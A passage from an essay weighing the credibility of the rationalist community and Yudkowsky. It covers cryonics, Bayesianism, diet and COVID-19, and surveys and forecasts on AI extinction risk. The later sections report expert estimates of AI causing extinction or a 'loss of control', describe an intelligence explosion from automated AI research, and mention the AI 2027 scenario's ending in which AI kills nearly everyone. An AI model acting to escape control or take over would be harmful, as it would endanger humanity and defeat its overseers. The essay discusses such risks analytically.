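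Getting tissue to work again is a separate problem. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdas and colleagues (2026) cooled mouse brain tissue to a glassy state and rewarmed it. The hippocampus, a region important for memory, recovered briefly, and its cells could still strengthen their connections in the way researchers think underlies learning. German told Science Focus, in *We're closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*, that the result removes the objection that adult brain tissue is too fragile, but that he had not shown how to preserve a whole animal.

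Surgeons at the University of Minnesota have gone further with pig kidneys. Phelan (2026), in *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year*, reports that they cooled the organs to −150°C with little damage to their vital functions. The surgeons warmed the kidneys evenly by heating tiny iron oxide particles inside them, and the transplanted kidneys produced urine, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). The team has not yet shown that such a kidney can keep an animal alive for long.

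A kidney only has to filter blood, though, whereas a brain could be revived without its memories, and the person would still be lost. These results should somewhat raise the odds that cryonics will work, but none of them comes close to reviving a person.

### Strong Bayesianism

Nearly all scientists use prior odds at times. Alexander's example is a well-conducted review of experiments on psychic powers. If there were no effect, results that strong would turn up less than once in eight billion tries. Hardly anyone was convinced, because psychic powers were so improbable to begin with. The dispute is over whether the same approach can settle questions for which there is no experimental evidence.

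One difficulty is how to measure simplicity. Yudkowsky's measure, the length of the shortest computer program that expresses a theory, depends on the programming language, and no general procedure can find the shortest program. When theories make different predictions, enough data will outweigh the choice of language. But many-worlds and its main rivals make the same predictions for every experiment so far, so the choice of language could decide which theory counts as simplest.

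The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi object on other grounds, even though Gelman is a leading user of Bayesian methods. Statisticians usually know that all their models are false, so asking for the probability that one of them is true makes little sense. In practice they fit a model, look for where its predictions fail, and invent a better one. Bayes's theorem helps them fit a model but not invent one, and if nobody has thought of the right hypothesis, they can only use it to divide the probability among wrong ones.

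Hallquist objected that people are not ideal reasoners. He wrote that abandoning the rules of science because a perfect reasoner wouldn't need them is like abolishing the police because Superman wouldn't need them. Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied that he wanted another tool alongside science. He had asked two of the best psychiatrists in his state the same questions about treatment and received opposite answers, and his patients could not wait fifty years for more studies.

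That is a good reason to use probabilities when a decision can't wait, but a much weaker reason to think they can settle a question in physics. Aaronson notes that even theoretical physicists rarely get far without testing their ideas against nature, because they overlook hidden premises and gaps in their arguments.

### Zombies

Yudkowsky considered the impossibility of zombies certain enough to serve as an anchor question. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 53% of professional philosophers agreed or leaned towards agreeing that zombies are impossible, with 37% calling them conceivable but impossible and 16% inconceivable. About 24% accepted or leaned towards the view that they are possible. Yudkowsky is unusual mainly in being so certain, and in treating the whole idea as a confusion.

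Hallquist's defence of the philosopher David Chalmers, the best-known advocate of the zombie argument, shows why the question remains open. Yudkowsky's main argument is against the view that consciousness has no effect on the physical world. Chalmers knew that many people find this view crazy, but he argued that his own position was not quite the same and that its rivals have equally serious problems. A philosopher can therefore agree that consciousness must help to explain why people write about it and still think zombies are possible.

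Hallquist also accused Yudkowsky of claiming to have a secret solution to the problem of consciousness, which he would sell for several thousand dollars. The source was an author's note in which Yudkowsky auctioned a day of his time and said the winner could use it to hear the secret, which was "not as exciting as it sounds". Alexander thought this was weak evidence that Yudkowsky was secretive. Yudkowsky had published at least half a million words of his opinions and had argued about philosophical zombies with Chalmers in the comments on LessWrong.

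### Diet

Yudkowsky's claim that dietary scientists had killed millions of people relied on Gary Taubes. As Alexander explains it, Taubes's main idea is that hunger normally keeps people at a healthy weight, but refined carbohydrates disrupt it. If so, people who cut out those carbohydrates should be able to eat as much as they like of everything else.

LessWrong published a detailed attack on Taubes long before the dispute with Alexander. In *Critiquing Gary Taubes, Part 1*, Hallquist (2013) argued that Taubes gets a lot wrong, and that the experts he claims to refute already accept much of what he gets right. Mainstream researchers knew that complicated and poorly understood mechanisms regulate how much people eat and how much energy they burn. They also knew that low-carbohydrate diets can work, which they attributed to people eating fewer calories on them.

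Yudkowsky replied in the comments that an endocrinologist had just told him to cut down on saturated fat, the sort of advice Taubes attacked. Another reader explained that meeting such a doctor is more likely if Taubes describes the mainstream correctly, though this was only one doctor. Yudkowsky also called the advice some of the worst anyone could give, but the World Health Organization still recommended limiting saturated fat in 2023.

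Taubes co-founded an organisation that paid for trials of his ideas. In one, published in 2016, Kevin Hall and colleagues kept 17 overweight men in research wards and switched them to a diet with very little carbohydrate but the same number of calories. The men burned slightly more energy but did not lose fat any faster. In a larger trial, published in 2018, Christopher Gardner and colleagues assigned 609 adults to a low-carbohydrate or a low-fat diet for a year. The low-carbohydrate group lost 6.0 kg on average and the low-fat group 5.3 kg, a difference that chance could explain.

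Taubes can still partly defend his view. Gardner told both groups to avoid sugar and refined flour, so the trial did not isolate the effect of the foods Taubes blames most. In a third trial, people who had already lost weight burned about 200 more calories a day on a low-carbohydrate diet, though critics dispute how the researchers measured this. But if refined carbohydrates were the whole problem, cutting carbohydrates should have shown a much clearer advantage by now.

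Alexander had come to a similar conclusion in 2015. He thought about half of Taubes's claims were wrong, a quarter were right but already well known, and a quarter were right and not known widely enough. He also defended part of what Yudkowsky had said. American guidelines had recommended limiting total fat since 1980, and the experts advising on the 2015 edition proposed dropping the limit. Leading nutrition researchers wrote that the old policy had failed to account for the harm from highly processed carbohydrates.

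Alexander added that obesity kills about 370,000 people a year, and that if the faulty advice had made it even 10% worse, "millions of deaths" would be no exaggeration. But the 10% is an assumption, and it would mean about 1.1 million deaths over thirty years.

The critics Yudkowsky relied on were partly right about the old advice, but their main alternative did poorly. He seems to have been willing to listen, though. Alexander says Yudkowsky once sent him a diet book to review and accepted his judgment that it was wrong.

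### COVID-19

Members of the community often cite their response to COVID-19 as a success. In the last days of February 2020, the blogger Jacob Falkovich urged LessWrong readers to prepare for the virus without waiting for permission from the people around them. He compared the public to people who stay in a room filling with smoke because nobody else has got up. Other members began collecting practical advice on the forum.

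Health authorities had already raised the alarm. The World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on 30 January. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, told reporters that the question was when the virus would spread in the United States, and that the disruption to daily life might be severe. Falkovich's warning came two or three days after hers. He was ahead of many ordinary people and politicians, but experts had already seen the danger.

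The rationalists have a better case on masks. On 29 February the US surgeon general told the public to stop buying them, saying they did not protect ordinary people. Alexander reviewed the evidence on 23 March and concluded they probably gave some protection. The CDC began recommending cloth face coverings on 3 April. But people in much of East Asia were already wearing masks, so he was siding with some health authorities against others. The forum's advice was also uneven, and included putting copper tape on frequently touched surfaces, which turned out to help little because the virus spreads mainly through the air.

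Falkovich's warning was sensible about risk. Readers could buy food and medicine cheaply before they knew how bad things would get, and some did while their neighbours waited.

### Who chooses the cases?

| Belief | Claim and confidence | Expert opinion | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-worlds | Yudkowsky over 99%; LessWrong median 50% | 18% of 33 people in 2011; 15% of about 1,100 in 2025 | No |
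| Cryonics | Yudkowsky 80–90% for the core technology; LessWrong median about 10% overall | Median 41% that ideal preservation keeps some memories | No |
| Strong Bayesianism | The standard for all sound reasoning | Divided, even among Bayesian statisticians | No, and no experiment could settle it |
| Zombies are impossible | Treated as certain | About 53% of philosophers agree, 24% disagree | No |
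| Diet | Experts ignored their data and killed millions | Old limit on total fat was a mistake; cutting carbohydrates has no clear advantage | Partly, and mostly against Taubes |
| COVID-19 | Prepare now (late February 2020) | The CDC had given a similar warning days earlier | Yes, the warning was right |

The last row, COVID-19, doesn't really belong with the others. Yudkowsky had named the first five beliefs by 2009, before anyone could know how they would turn out. People added COVID-19 to the record after the warning had proved correct. If the virus had faded in March, few would remember the warning now, and a critic might cite it as an example of needless alarm.

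Selective examples can make an ordinary record look brilliant or terrible. Suppose a group makes thirty unusual claims and ten turn out to be true. An admirer can accurately list the ten successes, while a critic can accurately list ten of the twenty failures.

Admirers and critics can also describe the same case differently. In a 2017 book, Yudkowsky says he concluded from reading economics blogs that the Bank of Japan's mistakes were costing trillions of dollars. He reports that after the bank changed its leadership and policy, Japan's economy went from shrinking to growing by 2.3%. An admirer could count this as an amateur's success, while a critic could reply that the economy had already grown the year before the change.

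Hallquist also picked his cases, choosing opinions of Yudkowsky's that he thought were false or overconfident. Alexander replied that people willing to accept strange ideas before they are proven will inevitably accept some bad ones. This is true, but it would excuse almost any number of mistakes unless someone also counts the successes. A fair count would start from claims and probabilities that someone wrote down beforehand, and would score all of them.

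The package is the closest thing to such a list, and so far it has been tested once and partly failed. Someone who gets 60% of such questions right would fail a single test 40% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who gets only 20% right.

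## Does the case for AI risk still rest on this community's word?

The case for AI risk rests on this community's word much less than it used to. Several of the most eminent AI researchers now give the same warning, and so do many people who work at the companies building the most advanced systems. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. Some of these people first encountered the idea through Yudkowsky or Bostrom, though, so their views are not wholly independent of this community. And the forecasts that have come true so far were about how fast AI would improve, not whether it would cause a catastrophe.

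### How the worry spread

Warnings about AI are older than the rationalist community. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", a phrase Yudkowsky later adopted. But few AI researchers pursued these ideas, and hardly any treated the danger as a subject for research when Yudkowsky began writing about it.

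In the first edition of the standard AI textbook, published in the 1990s, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and his co-author already asked what would happen if the field succeeded. In the third edition, from 2009, they discussed machines with badly chosen goals and cited Yudkowsky. Russell has since argued that the usual way of building AI, giving a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can, becomes dangerous once the machine is capable enough to resist correction.

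Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, became worried about AI risk much later. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He had come to think that digital minds might be better than biological ones, because many copies of a model can each learn something different and then pool what they learn. In late 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10–20%. Bengio has said he knew the arguments for years but did not take them seriously until ChatGPT appeared.

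All three men signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it.

By 2026 the warnings were also coming from inside the AI companies. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control it, though their text doesn't mention extinction. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing that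 process.

Jacob Coxon, 27, was blunter when he resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior people soften this when they talk to the press (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). AI pioneers backed his warning, Chivers reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, said he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

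Others gave numbers, several of which the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman lists in a note to his essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). According to the note, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

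These people chose to speak, several of them just after a colleague had resigned in public, so their numbers are a poor guide to what the typical researcher thinks.

### What surveys of researchers find

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled authors of papers at leading AI conferences since 2016. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reprints a question from that round on how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who got this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

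The median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, when researchers were asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". So the typical researcher's estimate hardly moved in the years when Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. It was already high in 2016, considering how few researchers talked about the danger then. But the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022.

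None of these figures is precise. In 2022 the median estimate for the chance of extinction because humans fail to control AI was 10%, while the median for extinction from AI for any reason was 5%. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because it includes it. But different people answered the two questions, and so many answers lie near 5% or 10% that a small change in who responds can move the median from one to the other. Respondents also disagreed widely, with 48% putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more and 25% putting it at zero.

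Critics have questioned the surveys' neutrality. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses them alongside effective altruism, whose critics think that speculation about the distant future distracts people from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That complaint is about priorities, and it could be correct even if 5% is a fair estimate. A reader raised a more awkward problem, which was that the 2022 survey displayed MIRI's logo fairly prominently. Researchers who already took MIRI seriously may have been more willing to answer. The organisers replied that they had no good way to check. Another team asked a similar question in 2019 and got a median of 2%. Katja Grace, who has led the AI Impacts survey four times, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust it is because of misunderstandings.

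Whatever bias the surveys have, it is small next to what happens when the respondents choose themselves for their interest in the subject.

| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on the subject, before it began | 40–60% | 50.5% |

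The questions differ slightly, and AI advanced a great deal between the first survey and the other two. But the people who run AI safety organisations were about five times as worried as the typical AI researcher, so an outsider who asked only them would get a misleading idea of expert opinion.

More recent surveys of experts ask about other things. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carries on as usual. These estimates are not directly comparable to the 5% by an unspecified date, because the examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%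 in the experts' estimates: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. Someone could worry about all five and still think extinction very unlikely. The experts' answers are also not independent, because this was a Delphi study, in which participants usually see a summary of the group's answers between rounds and can revise their own.

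Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more because they see systems before the public does, or they may have absorbed their employers' optimism about the product.

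*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another survey, from November 2026, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is compatible with a median of 5%, because most people would want an airline to ground a plane that had a one in twenty chance of crashing. The public leans the same way. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans hold that view, though many of them are thinking about jobs.

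### How independent is the support?

Some of the newer voices have long ties to this community. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, and Christiano has argued with Yudkowsky about AI for well over a decade. Both have formed their own views, and Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about a lot, but neither is an outsider who reached his conclusions about AI risk separately.

Gregory Lewis, who advocates epistemic modesty, says that people who think they know something the experts don't should test this by publishing their evidence. Strong evidence should persuade the experts who see it, so if they barely change their minds, it was probably weaker than it looked. He also describes a bet in which a contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's case, and whoever wrongly predicted the expert's reaction pays the fee.

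Yudkowsky has been publishing his case since the early 2000s, long enough to apply Lewis's test, and he partly passes. Hardly anyone in the field once shared his concern. Now two of the three researchers who won the Turing Award for neural networks support it, and most researchers want more work on safety. But LeCun, the third winner, has known the arguments for just as long and rejects them. In the 2022 survey, which came close to applying Lewis's test directly, researchers read an argument for an intelligence explosion and judged whether it was broadly correct. The median answer was "about even chance". That is respectable support for an idea that most of the field once ignored, but far too little to justify near-certainty.

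It is also hard to tell what changed people's minds. Hinton's explanation starts from how neural networks share what they learn, which draws little on the Sequences, and Bengio changed his mind only when he saw what ChatGPT could do. Their views are therefore better evidence than if an essay had persuaded them.

Even an expert who was won over by an essay counts for something. He knows the field, has probably heard the objections, and could have found a mistake that an ordinary reader would miss. What he can't do is vouch for the argument against mistakes that experts in general would miss. Suppose you think the argument is as likely to be sound as not, and that if it does contain a mistake, there is one chance in four that it is too subtle for experts to notice. You then learn that a great many experts have read the argument and accepted it. This practically rules out an obvious mistake,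 which leaves the 50% chance that the argument is sound and the 12.5% chance that it contains a subtle mistake:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125) = 80%

More converts cannot raise your confidence above 80%, because they would all miss the same subtle mistake. Someone who reached the same conclusion from different premises could raise it further, since the mistake might not affect those premises. The warnings from Turing, Wiener and Good are therefore stronger evidence than you would expect from only three people, although they wrote briefly on the subject and had no modern system to examine.

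Lewis admits that his approach gets harder when it is unclear who the experts are. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would have said that a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones was impossible, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project knew it was possible. He suggests looking at which way people change their minds when the groups talk to each other. On AI, the well-known changes of mind have mostly been towards worry. But a researcher who quietly stops worrying doesn't make the news, so some changes in the other direction may have gone unnoticed.

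### Who expected the progress?

Forecasts of AI capabilities are one part of this subject that can be checked against results. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared many of these forecasts with what happened. He concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected whatever those leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

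The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His prediction was higher than most forecasts, but the best models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

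One of the most accurate forecasts came from people close to the rationalist community. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 whose authors include Scott Alexander, described progress so fast that many readers found it absurd. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as it described. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then.

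Not everything sped up. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

Outsiders could more easily decide whom to believe if the people most worried about AI were also the best forecasters. The evidence from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats to humanity, is mixed. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups were badly wrong, though the more worried experts were less so. Across all subjects, however, the more accurate forecasters were no more worried than the rest. Many of the questions had nothing to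 do with AI, so an advantage on AI alone could easily fail to show up in the overall results.

### Yudkowsky's own forecasts

Yudkowsky's record goes back much further and looks worse. In 2022 he wrote that humanity was almost certain to die and could only hope to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance who thought many readers were taking this on trust, replied by collecting examples of earlier predictions. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, regards two of them as clear failures:

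- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute even began designing a programming language, Flare, for the purpose.

A third example is more open to dispute. In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team with a few deep insights and modest computers building an AI that rewrote its own code and quickly took over the world. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated knowledge mattered more, and AI has since improved mainly through huge amounts of computing power and data. But Hanson didn't foresee modern AI either. He praised Cyc, a project to write common sense into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

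Garfinkel noted in 2022 that many researchers had stopped believing in a very sudden takeoff. Part of Yudkowsky's picture has since come to look more plausible, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* now consider rapid acceleration a real risk once AI can do AI research. But if it happens, it will happen in some of the largest data centres ever built, rather than in a basement.

Garfinkel's other examples are that Yudkowsky treated incomplete arguments as nearly decisive, relied too heavily on a theorem about rational choice, and never publicly took his failed predictions into account. Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and gave about a 50% chance that he would end up correcting something. He later conceded that he had not properly supported his main claim, that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to any other clever person who has thought about AI risk for a long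 time. He also said he might drop the example about rational choice, but he still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

In the most forceful reply, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued that nobody does original work without making mistakes, and that Yudkowsky's critics have cleaner records largely because they never made big claims. He thought deferring to someone is mainly useful for learning which ideas deserve attention, and that Yudkowsky had identified such ideas better than almost anyone. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but would still give his outlook a lot of weight after correcting for that. Another commenter called Yudkowsky the best person in the world to listen to about AI between 2004 and 2014, but warned readers not to adopt his probabilities.

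Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky is unusually original but denied that originality makes someone's estimates reliable. He pointed out that whoever first proposed many-worlds would not necessarily be the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and they may have been early because they were more confident than the evidence warranted. He saw more evidence of good judgment in people such as Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who first dismissed AI risk, then changed his mind and wrote about why he had been wrong.

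Ngo and Garfinkel are mostly answering different questions. Ngo has the better argument on whether an outsider should read about AI risk at all, because the subject Yudkowsky promoted turned out to matter, but Garfinkel has the better one on whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 99%. That chance affects the value of other work, as Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, illustrated in the same discussion. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an engineered plague from causing human extinction makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000, so work on it loses nearly all its value. If the chance is below 50%, that work loses less than half its value. Garfinkel's own estimate was a low to middle single-digit percentage, close to the median in the surveys of AI researchers.

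### Speed and catastrophe

Nearly all the failed predictions in Garfinkel's list and the successful ones in Todd's concern when a technology would arrive or how it would be built. Even the forecast about nanotechnology failed because the technology didn't appear, so nobody learned whether it would have been as deadly as Yudkowsky thought.

*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and one in which people slow AI development and keep control. Events up to late 2026 fit the beginning fairly well, but both endings share that beginning, so the fit doesn't show which ending is more likely.

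Being right about speed does support part of the case for AI risk, since the argument needs powerful AI to be possible. How far this should raise someone's estimate depends on what they doubted before. Suppose that in 2022 a sceptic gave powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving within her lifetime, and gave it a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. Her overall estimate was

0.5 × 0.1 = 5%

If progress since then has made her certain that powerful AI is coming, her estimate rises to 10%. It can go higher only if she also raises the second number. She might have reason to, because faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control the systems, but Todd's results don't measure how dangerous those systems would be. If someone never doubted that powerful AI was coming, but rejected the warnings because he expected engineers to keep it under control, the speed alone gives him no reason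 to change his estimate.

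## Is it fair to judge someone's claims about AI by their other beliefs?

It is fair to judge someone's claims about AI by their other beliefs if you can't check the claims yourself and can learn something from those beliefs about how the person reasons. It is unfair to treat an odd belief as a refutation of the claims, or to consider people less credible just because they are unlike you, which experiments suggest people do very easily. Odd beliefs can also make a warning less persuasive without making it less likely to be true.

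### Errors in a subject you know

The novelist Michael Crichton described a habit of newspaper readers that he called Gell-Mann amnesia, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. A physicist reads an article about physics and finds that the journalist has misunderstood the subject, sometimes so badly that the article reverses cause and effect. The physicist then turns the page and reads about Palestine as if the rest of the paper were more accurate. He ought to trust the rest of the paper less, because the same editors approved both articles.

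Gregory Lewis argues that poor work in several subjects is a reason to expect poor work in the next. By this reasoning, a philosopher who finds elementary mistakes in an essay on philosophical zombies should be warier of what the same author writes about AI.

A reader who finds a mistake in one piece of writing should distrust another only to the extent that the two have something in common. A mistake in Yudkowsky's essays on physics is a reason to read his essays on AI more carefully, but hardly a reason to doubt Geoffrey Hinton, who came to his worries by thinking about neural networks. The mistake also has to be real. Someone who has only heard that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics sounds crazy hasn't found an error in Yudkowsky's essays, and even a physicist who rejects many-worlds can usually say only that Yudkowsky was far too sure of it. That is still relevant, because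 someone who is too sure about physics may be too sure about AI.

Lewis also quotes St Augustine, who wrote that even non-Christians know something about the stars, eclipses, animals and stones. Augustine called it "a disgraceful and dangerous thing" for them to hear a Christian talk nonsense about these subjects while claiming to explain Scripture. He asked how they would then believe Christians about the resurrection of the dead.

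Crichton and Augustine describe much the same reaction but judge it differently. Crichton thinks the newspaper reader should lose trust, because errors on one subject are evidence about a source's reliability on others. Augustine was certain of the resurrection, so he thought a listener who rejected it because a believer had foolish ideas about astronomy would be missing the truth. He worried that such errors would make a true claim less persuasive. An outsider who hears a strange claim from someone who warns about AI may lose trust for either reason, but only Crichton's bears on whether the warning is true.

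### Which beliefs are relevant?

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga defends what he calls the equal weight view. He argues that if you thought beforehand that a friend was as likely as you to get a question right, you should still think so after learning that she disagrees with you.

Suppose you and the friend judge who won each of a long series of races, and you give yourself a 70% chance of being right whenever you disagree. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times. Elga thinks it is absurd that you would then conclude you were the better judge without having been told any of the results.

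Elga's view seems to require people to give up nearly every controversial opinion, since most of us have clever friends who disagree. He answers with the example of Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. To decide how far to trust Beth, Ann must set aside her own reasoning about abortion, but she can consider their earlier arguments about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is about abortion and needn't give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own. If she thinks Beth has been wrong consistently enough, Beth's disagreement should make her *more* confident.

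An outsider may judge rationalists' credibility by their answers to related questions, but not by their views on AI risk itself. It is circular to distrust rationalists because they fear AI and then dismiss that fear because they are untrustworthy.

It is less clear which questions are related closely enough to AI for someone's views on them to matter. Earlier forecasts about technology are probably the closest, so *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* is a better model for critics than a list of strange opinions. Ben Garfinkel wrote it after reading old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the worry about AI, which left him thinking Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realised. Among the community's unorthodox beliefs, strong Bayesianism is the most closely related to AI and beliefs about diet are the least.

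One weakness of Elga's rule is that Beth can use it too, so both women may follow it perfectly and each end up surer of her own view. Elga notes that the people we regard as our equals on a controversial subject tend to already agree with us. Yudkowsky's anchor questions have the same weakness.

### Experts outside their field

A person can also lose credibility by making confident claims on too many subjects, even if the listener can't tell which claims are wrong. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) discusses experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack competence, which he defines as having enough of the field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it.

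His main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against nuclear weapons. Pauling also claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, and makers of vitamin pills helped pay for his campaign to promote the vitamin. When medical researchers tested the claim and found no such benefit, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

Such trespassing is hard to avoid, because many questions belong to several fields at once. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, and few people are expert in all four. Ballantyne considers three excuses that a trespasser might offer, and thinks each of them rarely works:

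- **The other field has nothing relevant to offer.** This is a good reason to ignore astrologers, but outsiders are bad at telling which fields are worthless.
- **The trespasser's own evidence settles the question.** If it did, you would expect the experts to have stopped arguing.
- **The trespasser's skills carry over.** They sometimes do, but he still lacks the other field's evidence.

Yudkowsky has used something like all three. He has said that dietary scientists ignored their own data, that simplicity settles the case for many-worlds, and that Bayes's theorem applies to everything.

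Ballantyne describes an old experiment that gives the last of these some support. Schoolboys in Cincinnati shot BB guns at a target under water. Because water bends light, the target wasn't where it seemed to be. When the experimenters changed its depth, boys who had learned how refraction works needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who hadn't. So a general principle can help in a new situation. But the new task was very similar to the old one, and the boys could see when they missed, which someone applying Bayes's theorem to zombies can't do.

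Ballantyne objects to people giving confident opinions on other fields without learning enough about them, not to their looking into those fields. The economics blogger Noah Smith still reads him as telling people to stick to their own fields, and asks in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* who gets to decide where the boundaries of expertise lie. That is a fair question about AI risk, since it was hardly anyone's field in 2000.

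In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers, people who make judgments outside their own field, have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit. But they add that a justified trespasser must also know whom to defer to and take those people's opinions very seriously. Yudkowsky only partly meets this standard. He sent readers to physicists for a second opinion, but remained almost certain of the many-worlds interpretation himself.

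AI risk involves computer science, economics, psychology and politics, so nearly everyone who has a firm opinion about it is judging some questions outside their own field. One example is a machine learning researcher who is sure that governments would shut down a dangerous system in time. Ballantyne's argument about trespassing gives all of these people a reason to be less confident, including those who say there is nothing to worry about.

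Pauling's chemistry was excellent, and it would have been a serious mistake to reject it because of his claims about vitamins. Hardly anyone was tempted to, because other chemists had tested his work and didn't need to rely on his judgment.

### When you can check the argument

An argument's validity doesn't depend on who makes it. If you can follow every step of a proof, you can judge it without considering the author's other beliefs, such as their views on cryonics.

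Most people can see that the conclusion of the argument about AI follows if all six premises in Thorstad's list are true. The premises are much harder to check, so most readers have to rely on someone else and have good reason to care how that person thinks. Even a reader who thinks she can judge the premises may miss a flaw in a clever argument, so she might reasonably keep a little of her suspicion.

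LessWrong users argued about this in 2010. One advised people who couldn't evaluate Yudkowsky's claims to learn more first. He said he couldn't evaluate physics research either, and didn't try to work out who was right by watching physicists quarrel. Another user asked him to imagine a politician who must decide whether to fund an AI project but has no time to study the subject. The user asked whether the politician should trust a fringe group that predicts disaster when the experts see no danger.

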